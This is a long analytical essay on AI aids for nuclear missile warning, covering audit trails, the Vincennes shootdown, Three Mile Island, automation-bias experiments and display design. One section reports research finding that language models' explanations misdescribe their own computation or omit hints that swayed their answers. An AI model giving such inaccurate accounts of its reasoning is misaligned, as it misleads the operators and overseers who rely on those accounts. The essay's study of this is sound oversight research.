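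Sankaran proposes using AI to challenge alerts rather than to speed up warning, because he thinks existing systems are already fast and further speed would add little. An algorithm trained on past false alerts and system failures could examine an alert from several perspectives and argue that no attack is under way. He models this role on Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general who recommended against raising US readiness in 1983, when parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. A presidential advisory board later called that decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots was right without knowing how alarmed the Soviet leadership was, which makes his decision a problematic precedent.

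An aid of this kind would at least give someone in a hurried conference the job of looking for a harmless explanation. Training it would be hard. Routine false tracks are plentiful, but only a few documented alarms reached senior officers, and their causes were very different. Accuracy would be a useless measure, since a program that called every track false would be right 99.9% of the time at the published ratio. A better measure is how much more often the aid finds harmless explanations for false alerts than for real attacks. If it found one for 90% of false alerts and 30% of real attacks, finding one would only cut the odds of a real attack to a third of their earlier value, so an alert that had looked 50% likely to be real would still be 25% likely. The aid would also need data that the original alert did not use, or it would tend to repeat the same mistakes. An enemy who knew how it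 worked might try to supply the harmless explanation.

Two kinds of evidence would settle much of the argument. Warning centres could publish, or show to cleared auditors, how many false alerts reached each level of conference before and after a new aid entered service, and how many real launches the aid missed. Researchers could also give crews the same false alerts with and without the aid, and check whether the number they believe rises anywhere near fivefold. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a small step in this direction, a trial of a classifier and a false-data filter with six Space Force satellite operators and synthetic data. Six operators are too few to measure a change in how often crews believe a rare false alarm.

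## Why does the audit trail not help while the decision is being made?

An American missile-warning crew has about three minutes to assess an alert, which is too little time to search an audit trail designed for people who have weeks. Most modern systems can keep such a trail, and an officer who doubts a high-confidence alert could in principle use it to look up how the software produced the alert. If the software combined readings from two objects or mistook glare for a plume, the trail probably contains the evidence.

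### What the record holds and who reads it

A full audit trail for a warning aid would hold at least the following.

| Part of the record | Example | Use in a later review |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Satellite readings with times and positions | Check that the data were real, recent and about one object |
| Model version and settings | Version 5.2, alert threshold 0.80 | Run the same software on the same data again |
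| Intermediate scores | 4 for missile, 1 for aircraft, 0 for background | Find the step where the error arose |
| Output | "Missile", 94% | Compare the alert with what happened |
| User actions | An operator opened the track at 04:12 and sent the report at 04:14 | Establish who knew what, and when |

Investigators use an audit trail to reconstruct events, engineers use it to reproduce a fault, and lawyers use it to decide whether someone broke a rule. In *AI on the Frontline*, Sarah Kreps (2025), a professor of government at Cornell University, calls for armed forces to attach uniform data to every recommendation made with AI, such as timestamps, model versions, thresholds and supporting evidence. She argues that without these data commanders cannot diagnose mistakes or reliably explain why a strike took place. Her purpose is oversight and review after the action, which is a good reason to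 keep the data, but they do little to help the crew on shift.

### Too many entries to read

A typical entry might read: "At 04:12:07 model 5.2 scored track 318 at 0.94 for missile, above the 0.80 threshold." That is 15 words. People read English silently at roughly 240 words a minute, so in three minutes an officer who did nothing else could read

3 × 240 = 720 words,

or 48 such entries. If the software wrote 400 entries while it produced the alert, reading them all would take

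400 × 15 / 240 = 25 minutes.

The figure of 400 is only an illustration, and a system that logs every reading would write far more. An officer who read 48 of the 400 entries in no particular order would have a 12% chance of reaching the one that mattered. A data mismatch is harder to find, because it shows only when someone compares two entries. The chance of reading both is

48/400 × 47/399 ≈ 1.4%.

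Nine people splitting the log could read all of it in three minutes, but the same person would get the two entries only about one time in nine.

New entries also keep arriving. If a entries arrive each minute and a reader gets through b, the entry that arrives at minute t has a × t entries in the queue up to and including itself. The reader finishes it at minute a × t / b, which is late by

(a/b − 1) × t.

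With 133 entries a minute and a reader who manages 16, the entry that arrives at minute three waits another 22 minutes.

A machine can fall behind in the same way, as happened during the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because their panel light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind events, and at one point it jammed and lost information.

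The accident took about two and a half hours to become serious. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980), written for the US nuclear regulator's official inquiry, reconstructs the first 150 minutes, by the end of which the reactor core was coming out of the water. An operator relying on a printer two and a half hours behind would have been reading about the start of the accident as the core became exposed.

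Software can now search a log instantly, so the length of the log matters less to an officer who knows what to look for. An officer who suspects that sunlight caused an alert could look up the angle of the sun. But at Thule in 1960, nobody had thought that the moon could cause a false alert, and a search tool would not have suggested it.

### Scores that leave the question open

Even if the officer finds the right entry, it might show only that brightness added 2.1 to the raw score for "missile" and movement added 1.4. Those numbers show why the software scored "missile" above "aircraft", but they would be the same for a sunlit cloud that looked just as bright and seemed to move just as fast. To tell whether the missile is real, the officer needs information from outside the calculation, such as the position of the sun or the view from a second satellite.

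An audit trail would probably not have helped the Soviet crew who had to judge a false missile alert in September 1983, even though their system used no machine learning. Their checks had found no malfunction, and a complete log would presumably have shown every step working as designed.

Tshilidzi Marwala is more hopeful that a readable record could help. In United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower* (2026), he recommends methods that produce readable rules instead of a neural network's numerical weights. One is rough set theory, which sorts cases into certain, possible and undetermined. If ten past troop movements looked alike on every recorded indicator, and seven were exercises and three were mobilisations, the method would classify an eleventh that looked the same as undetermined. Marwala argues that policymakers could then verify what the system relies on and challenge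 its assumptions. He would keep complex models for finding risks and use the readable ones to explain them.

Readable rules would help most where analysts have days, as they often do when judging whether an enemy is preparing to attack. They are less useful in missile warning. An officer could see at once that the software had applied the rule "bright and moving means missile", but would still have to find out whether it had detected a missile or something else that was bright and moving.

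### Records in different hands

The records behind a single alert can be spread across many systems and organizations. Shanahan counts more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications in the US Air Force alone. One command might hold the satellite readings, another the radar data, an intelligence agency an intercepted message, and the contractor the training data. An officer cleared to see the track may not be cleared to see the message that led the software to flag it.

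Some of the record may not exist because, as Kreps points out, commercial tools that troops adopt without approval will not generate the uniform data she wants. Allied records can also be hard to compare. NATO officials told Kreps that member states apply different confidence thresholds, so the same score could trigger an alert in one country's system but not in another's.

Governments could put more of these records in one place, although a spy could then steal more in a single break-in. They would have to do this before a crisis. Shanahan warns that during a crisis there may be no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence behind a nuclear recommendation, and he wants officials to trace those influences now.

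### Explanations that do not match the calculation

A language model could explain the log in a paragraph of plain English, but the explanation may not reflect the calculation behind the answer, even if it is shorter and easier to read than the log. The same is true of the confidence figure a model writes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One group of calculations estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

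In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, another Anthropic team, measured how often models' explanations leave out something that affected the answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to two models that write out their reasoning before answering. They added hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and examined the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the detail in an explanation does not show that it is accurate.

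Newer models have come out since then, and the result has limits. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran a similar test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), but with hints that a model could use only after working something out. The models then almost always wrote out their working. A written account is therefore more trustworthy when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps. An aid that calculates a missile's path from six readings might have to show its steps, but one that connects two ships because their names look alike doesn't need to, and its explanation could leave out the resemblance. The wording of an analyst's question can also act as a hint, and the explanation may not mention its influence.

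People's accounts of their own decisions can also be wrong, and in one military case investigators could compare such accounts with a second-by-second record.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the military. It was a scheduled flight to Dubai, leaving 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

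The ship carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced radar and weapons-control system. Aegis tracked aircraft, but the crew had to identify their type. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention. One of the ship's two large guns had jammed. The ship turned sharply at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center, where the crew assessed the sensor data.

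The first serious error was attributing a military identification code to the airliner, whose transponder sent only a civilian one. About three minutes after take-off, the sailor responsible for identification saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. He had selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His equipment accepted replies only from a set distance, which stayed fixed near the airfield as the airliner flew on. Unusual air layers were carrying radio signals further than normal that day, so the investigators thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computer never attached the military code to the airliner's track.

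The second error concerned altitude. As the aircraft came within about 15 nautical miles, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, and others believed the same. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after his first report. The ship's data tapes contradict what the crew members reported or later recalled.

| Crew reports and recollections | Data on the tapes |
|---|---|
| A military identification code | Only the civilian code, 6760 |
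| Descending towards the ship | Climbing continuously until the first missile hit, at 13,500 feet |
| A speed of about 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| A height of about 7,800 feet around the time of firing | 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship |

Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and one said he could not get the number out of his mind. Investigators found that altitude on the tapes, but it was recorded 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

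A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July. A naval laboratory in Virginia received them on 6 July and sent its first results on 8 and 9 July. The head of the laboratory's Aegis office called the data as good as any his analysts had worked with. The data established what the airliner had done, but the first results came five days after the ship had shot it down.

The tapes did not show why the crew reported a descent. The investigators considered two explanations. The sailor might have read out the distance, which was falling, and others took it for the height, or he might have confused the two himself. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that under stress he unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected.

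Thirty years later, *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, gave another explanation. The Vincennes had first tracked the airliner as number 4474, while the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, tracked it as 4131. The ships exchanged data over a radio link, and the Vincennes adopted 4131. The computers then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

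The official timeline gives this some support. Less than two minutes before the firing, an operator briefly selected track 4474, then 110 nautical miles away and moving at 448 knots, close to the speed that crew members wrongly remembered for the airliner. But the timeline does not show that anyone told Rogers about it. The investigators found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, and concluded that the data link had not mixed up tracks. That finding does not rule out that someone asked about the old number. A record of which tracks the captain and his two chief advisers selected might have resolved the matter, but the laboratory could not extract their console actions from the tapes.

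The crew could have seen that the airliner was climbing without the tapes, because small readouts at the consoles showed its correct height. One was directly in front of Captain Rogers's air-warfare adviser. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that a quick look would have shown the height increasing. The adviser trusted the spoken reports instead. The large screens that he and Rogers shared could not show height in real time. Fogarty's team thought Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on the computer's information.

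Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude alone would have changed the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and this one had not answered any warning. It is impossible to tell from the record who was right, because it contains the readings but not how much weight Rogers gave them.

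Others did read the live data correctly. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, judged the aircraft no threat because it was climbing, slow and sending out no radar signals, according to the US Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*. Some of his crew recognised the code as that of a commercial flight, but he did not find out in time. He assumed that the Vincennes had better information and kept his judgement to himself. His ship was not in a gun battle, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Rogers. The admiral in Bahrain who agreed to the engagement had no usable live data link and could not check what the Vincennes told him.

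### What later review achieves

The tapes did correct the public account. Crowe had first told reporters that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. By August the investigation had shown that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying more slowly, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to weigh the sincere recollections of the Vincennes's crew against those of the Sides's crew.

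Reviews also led to specific repairs. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at ways to show height on the large screens and to make the identification equipment follow the selected track. He also wanted crews to train with aircraft that imitated airliners. NORAD's changes after the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 came from similar reviews. Such repairs require exact knowledge of what went wrong, down to the distance setting on one console, and a summary written for a hurried commander would have left out that detail.

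The results for accountability were weaker. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist censured the air-warfare adviser by letter for failing to verify what he told the captain, but the secretary of defense had the letter withdrawn. Accountability also depends on whether the people who control a record release it. The tapes recorded when the Iranian gunboats turned towards the Vincennes, which was after Rogers had received permission to fire on them. According to the US Naval Institute, that time became public only in 1992, when Crowe testified to Congress.

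Logging plausibly deters carelessness. An analyst who knows that a supervisor can see whether he opened the source documents has a reason to open them. But the same log may make an officer reluctant to overrule the software, because an inquiry would find both the alert and the decision to ignore it. Neither the Vincennes nor Three Mile Island provides evidence on which effect is stronger.

People who build a record for investigators have reason to keep nearly everything, because they cannot know in advance which entry will matter. A display for operators can show only a few facts, so its designers must first work out which ones would change the decision. Malone and his co-authors found that nobody had done this thoroughly at Three Mile Island. As a result, the control room lacked some critical measurements and burdened the operators with information they did not need. A short operator standing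 in front of its upright panels could not see 503 of their 1,900 displays.

Investigators had an excellent record of events at the same plant because the reactor's supplier had installed a data recorder for the start-up period and never removed it. The recorder, which no regulation required, preserved much of what the later analysis needed, but it did not show the operators that the valve was open.

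## What do people do with an alert they cannot check?

An officer with no time to read a log and no second sensor must either follow an alert or ignore it. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. The opposite risk is ignoring a correct alert. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people stop responding after many false alarms, and algorithm aversion when they reject a reliable program's advice in favour of their own judgement.

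Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong alert. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert, even if another screen shows a missile. Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

### When following an alert makes sense

Suppose an alert is real with probability p. Ignoring a real one costs M, and acting on a false one costs F. Acting is the better choice on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

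p > F / (F + M).

If a miss would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act on an alert that is only 10% likely to be real, but that threshold rises to 90% if the false alarm would do nine times as much harm as the miss. A warning crew can therefore be right to report an alert that a president would be wrong to act on, because a mistaken report does far less harm than a mistaken launch.

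People who can't tell true alarms from false ones often follow a different rule. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, about nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as the share that were true. This is a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% is right only

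0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of the time. At the published ratio of 1,200 false alarms to one real missile event, the same habit would lead an operator to ignore nearly every alert, including nearly every real one.

Frequent false alarms do less harm when people can check the alerts themselves. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them late. The controllers could see both aircraft on their own screens, and had often changed a flight path before the alert sounded.

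Other conditions can lead people to trust automation too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, treat it as well established that time pressure makes people rely more on automation. They also cite work in which people with little self-confidence blamed their own judgement for a program's mistakes and kept relying on the program. But a visible failure can make people distrust a program that is usually reliable.

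*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An aid that is nearly always right gives its users little practice at spotting its errors. A heavy workload makes the problem worse, since checking takes attention that a busy operator needs for other tasks.

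### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

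Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, they did so about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from time pressure.

People with a moderate amount of experience with AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. The researchers combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. The estimated chance of switching was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The advice was often right, so switching was not necessarily an error, and these figures measure reliance on AI rather than mistakes.

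In the newer study, which counted mistakes, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
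|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as the researchers counted it | 44.4% | 45.1% |

So the cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI, and trust in AI. The researchers suspect military education helped but say they cannot prove it. The civilians had taken the survey three years earlier and came from nine countries. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited finished.

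The figures for rejecting right advice look alarming, but they probably overstate distrust. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about

702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

rounds with AI advice, and the researchers report 1,592. So the count apparently includes rounds in which the person had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

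Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets for this, because an officer should give more weight to a well-tested system. In the experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A contractor's claim of thorough testing could persuade a well-trained crew to trust an aid in conditions that the tests never covered.

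For missile warning, the main limitation is that the cadets' low error rate comes only from rounds in which people could check the advice. In the harder rounds, a distinguishing feature was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice by eye. Those rounds are closer to the situation of a crew with one satellite track and no radar.

### Explanations, and answering first

An explanation gives the person something to examine, but it may not help them recognize a false alert. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

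Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations do help under some conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI across five experiments. When a maze was difficult, a highlighted route helped people notice when the AI was wrong, because following the line took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations made little difference when the maze was easy or when checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze.

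Both results depend on whether the explanation makes the answer easier to check. If a highlighted path runs into a wall, a person can see the error. An officer told that a track's brightness and speed resemble a missile's has no similar way to check the alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which similarly reports that the most effective designs encourage people to verify an answer independently, while explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

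Another approach is to make people answer before they see the machine's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to those who don't.

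The aircraft experiments cannot confirm the benefit of answering before seeing the advice, because all participants did so, leaving no comparison group. Their error rates may therefore be lower than those of a crew whose screen shows "missile" from the start. Answering first also requires evidence other than the classifier's label. An operator could assess a plume's image before seeing the label, but an officer who receives only the label would have to guess.

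### From online samples to trained crews

Crews know their equipment and practise together, and the West Point results suggest that such preparation can matter. The civilians in those experiments were right in only about half of the practice rounds, no better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

Other differences could make crews do worse than the volunteers. Wrong advice was common in the experiments and arrived within a few minutes, whereas a warning operator may work for years without a serious false alarm and then face one that looks real. An experiment with ten rounds cannot reproduce the effect of those quiet years, or the fear of having missed an attack.

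Political leaders are a separate group. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a comparison of 162 experimental effects in which more than 98% pointed in the same direction for political elites and the public, and almost 90% were of similar size. On nuclear questions, however, other studies have found larger gaps between the two groups, as did Schwartz and Horowitz. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, a computer would launch automatically.

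Schwartz and Horowitz asked people how likely Russia was to carry out the threat, how likely an accidental launch was, and whether they would support defying the threat. They did not test how anyone responds to an alert. Among 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and of an accident by about 13. Among 117 members of Parliament, neither estimate changed significantly, but automation made them somewhat less willing to defy the threat.

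The researchers suggest that politicians may trust the testing a government would do before switching on such a system more than the public does. If so, the public's suspicion of machines is a poor guide to how leaders would respond to a machine's warning. Because the study included only 117 politicians and used an invented crisis, it supports caution about relying on online samples more than it supports any conclusion about leaders.

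### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy have trained their Patriot and Aegis crews to treat automation differently, which allows a comparison outside the laboratory.

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained the crews to trust the system's software. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on such systems for more than 35 years, writes that training relied too heavily on routine drills and gave crews too little practice in judging unfamiliar situations. The job was also badly suited to human attention, because crews watched for long stretches and then had only seconds to overrule a machine. The Center for a New American Security, which published the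 report, summarised the causes of the shootdowns as "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

On the Navy's Aegis ships, officers turn the captain's intentions into rules for which objects the system should treat as threats, based on features such as speed, height and heading. The captain approves these rules in advance. Paul Scharre describes this practice in *Army of None* (2018), and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, compares the Navy's approach with the Army's. The crew can choose how much to automate, and it keeps the most automatic setting for attacks too fast for people to handle. The crew therefore learns to see an automatic response as a decision its own captain made earlier, which may no longer suit the situation.

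The Navy's approach seems better suited to catching a machine's mistakes, but crews can still make their own. The Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the Gettysburg, which shot down an American jet in 2024, were both Aegis ships. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification of a civilian aircraft. The official investigation supports a narrower reading, that the crew neglected the correct altitude on its consoles, because Aegis had left the crew to decide what type of aircraft it was.

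A handful of incidents is not enough to show which training is safer. A warship has an experienced captain on board and a much larger crew than a Patriot battery. Patriot crews may also have less time to act against a short-range missile, so they relied on automation partly because of the task.

### When the machine is right

Better training and a better classifier would not remove every danger. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (October 2026) that accurate information can also lead to disastrous decisions. In their example, an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official takes the movement as possible preparation for an attack. The danger lies in this interpretation, which becomes harder to examine as more images and reports arrive.

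Slovic and Lin also point to psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of lives at stake. As evidence they cite a survey experiment with 2,957 American adults, reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026). Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win, and chose whether to continue it or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. For one group the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and for the other 2 million. Later, everyone chose again with both strikes available.

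| First strike option seen | Support for that strike | Support for either strike when both were on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40% |

Twenty times as many deaths reduced initial support by only four percentage points. Support depended much more on American losses. It rose for the smaller strike from 13.8%, when a lower, unstated number of American soldiers were expected to die, to 50% when the number was 40,000.

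Slovic and Lin stress that support for some kind of nuclear strike rose to 40% once people could compare the two strikes, because the larger one made the smaller one look acceptable. This applies only to the group that had seen the larger strike first. Some of the rise may also be consistent with stable views, since a person could reject killing 2 million people but accept killing 100,000 and have had no way to say so the first time. The gap between the groups is harder to explain with stable views. Both groups ended up with the same three options, yet 40% of one and 32% of the other chose a nuclear strike, so what people had seen earlier apparently affected their choice.

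The experiment did not involve AI, and the participants were members of the public with no crisis to manage. It supports the claim that people can weigh accurate numbers badly, but it doesn't measure whether AI makes this worse. It is also more about how people choose a response than whether they believe an alert. In an American warning conference the two are closely linked, because the same briefing covers the threat and the president's options.

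### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Governments often respond to worries about automation by promising that a person will decide. In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Messmer proposes extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states. The US nuclear command also promises to keep a human in the loop. Such promises prevent a machine from launching by itself, but they do much less to prevent a person from launching because of a machine's mistake.

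A person's approval makes an alert more credible only if that person is more likely to approve real alerts than false ones. Someone who sees only the alert cannot tell the two apart. If an officer receives 1,200 false alerts for every real one and they all look alike, the odds that an alert is false are still 1,200 to 1 after the officer approves it.

| What the officer does | False alerts passed on | Chance of passing on the real one |
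|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1,200 | 100% |
| Approves half | 600 | 50% |
| Approves what a second sensor confirms | 12 | 95% |

The last row assumes a second sensor that detects 95% of real missiles and wrongly confirms 1% of false alerts. An officer who approves half of the alerts stops 600 false ones, but an approved alert is no more likely to be real than before. The second sensor improves the odds that an approved alert is real from 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 13.

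Officers usually know something beyond the alert. Stanislav Petrov, for example, doubted in 1983 that a war would start with so few missiles. Such general knowledge is evidence, but it helps little against a realistic false alert. It can also mislead, because a crew that expects an attack will find a false alert more believable.

A person who is reluctant to act on an alert can still be useful, even if they cannot tell true alerts from false ones. Their reluctance works like a higher threshold for action. This may be appropriate for a nuclear launch, because a mistaken launch would be catastrophic and a president can wait for more evidence, but it would be dangerous in a Patriot crew facing a real missile. An engineer could also set a higher threshold in the software, so the person's advantage is the ability to ask questions, which requires time and someone to ask.

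Training can improve how people weigh what they see, as the West Point results suggest, but it cannot supply a missing sensor. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, places the responsibility earlier, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in the field. That is too strong for procedures, which commanders can change, and Navy and Army experience shows that crews can learn different habits. The argument is more convincing about evidence, because an officer can delay a decision or take the blame for it, but cannot catch a mistake if the screen would look the same whether the alert was true or false.

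## What can a system show its operator in the time available?

An officer can catch a false alert only if something on the screen differs from what a real attack would produce. The US military has begun to ask for warning software that gives officers information to check for such a difference. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, invited companies to propose an AI tool that would combine satellite images, live video, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The invitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires confidence scores, "transparent reasoning" and data provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from. New data must reach the display within five seconds of arriving, with a goal of two seconds.

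This deadline applies to the software. DIU sets no limit on how long a person may need to check an alert, although a missile-warning crew has only about three minutes. Cutting the processing time from five seconds to two would give the crew less than 2% more time. A display that let an officer find the number of independent sources in 20 seconds instead of a minute would save 40 seconds. A buyer could set a limit for this task in a contract, for example by requiring that nine in ten trained operators find the number within 15 seconds.

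Other terms are just as open to interpretation. "Transparent reasoning" could mean three lines of evidence or a log of a thousand entries. The requirements do not mention calibration or a maximum rate of false alarms. One requirement is for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects when the data are degraded. Poor data should usually lower confidence, but companies have an incentive to display a higher number because doing so could meet the requirement. Companies that pass the first round will receive a letter with more details, which may resolve some of these problems.

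Peck describes the planned system as open-source, but the invitation calls for open standards, which allow different companies' products to exchange data but do not let anyone read the code.

The software must also handle bursts of up to five gigabytes a minute, about 200 times the normal flow. Officers can't speed up their reading to match, so the designers must decide what to show them.

### Keeping the sensors apart

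An operator who sees only a single fused result can miss a fault in the software that combines the data. In June 1980 officers recognised NORAD's missile reports as false partly because some satellite and radar data also reached them directly. A warning aid can allow the same check by showing each sensor's own result beside the fused one. The separate results have to bypass the fusion software, or one fault could change them all.

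Separate results also let the crew see whether two sensors that rely on different physics have confirmed the attack. But a blank beside "radar" is ambiguous. The radar may have covered the area and detected nothing, or the object may still be below its horizon. The likelihood ratio of the radar's silence is

(1 − r) / (1 − f),

where r is the chance that the radar would by now have detected a real missile, and f is the chance of a false detection when there is none. If r is 95% and f is 1%, the ratio is about 0.05, so silence cuts the odds of a real missile to a twentieth. If the object is still below the horizon, both chances are zero, the ratio is 1 and the silence means nothing. In Blair's timeline of an attack from Russia, ground radars detect the missiles 10 to 15 minutes after launch, long after the crews' first report. The display should therefore read "not yet in view" or "in view,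 nothing detected".

Extra data lines cost money and can create new disagreements if command posts process the same data differently, as NORAD and others still did in 1985. A separate reading also helps only if someone looks at it. The crew of the Vincennes neglected their altitude readouts, which is a reason to display any reading that could overturn an alert next to the alert itself.

### Counting sources instead of reports

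Several reports can repeat one observation, and anyone who treats them as independent will be overconfident. To prevent this, a system can give each observation an identification number when a sensor or agency first records it, and keep the number attached when someone copies or summarises the record. The display then counts each number once and shows, for example, "five reports, two original sources".

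The count fails when a number gets lost, for example because an analyst retells a report in new words. Suppose four reports all repeat a fifth, and each has a 10% chance of losing its number. The chance that at least one of them will pass for a new source is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

The system should therefore list a record without a number as "origin unknown" and leave it out of the count. The count will then sometimes understate the evidence for a real attack, so the crew still needs to see that the record exists.

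Two sources are not necessarily independent, because two infrared satellites can detect the same glare. An alert that reads "two infrared satellites, no radar" is therefore more useful than one that reads "two sources", and it is almost as short.

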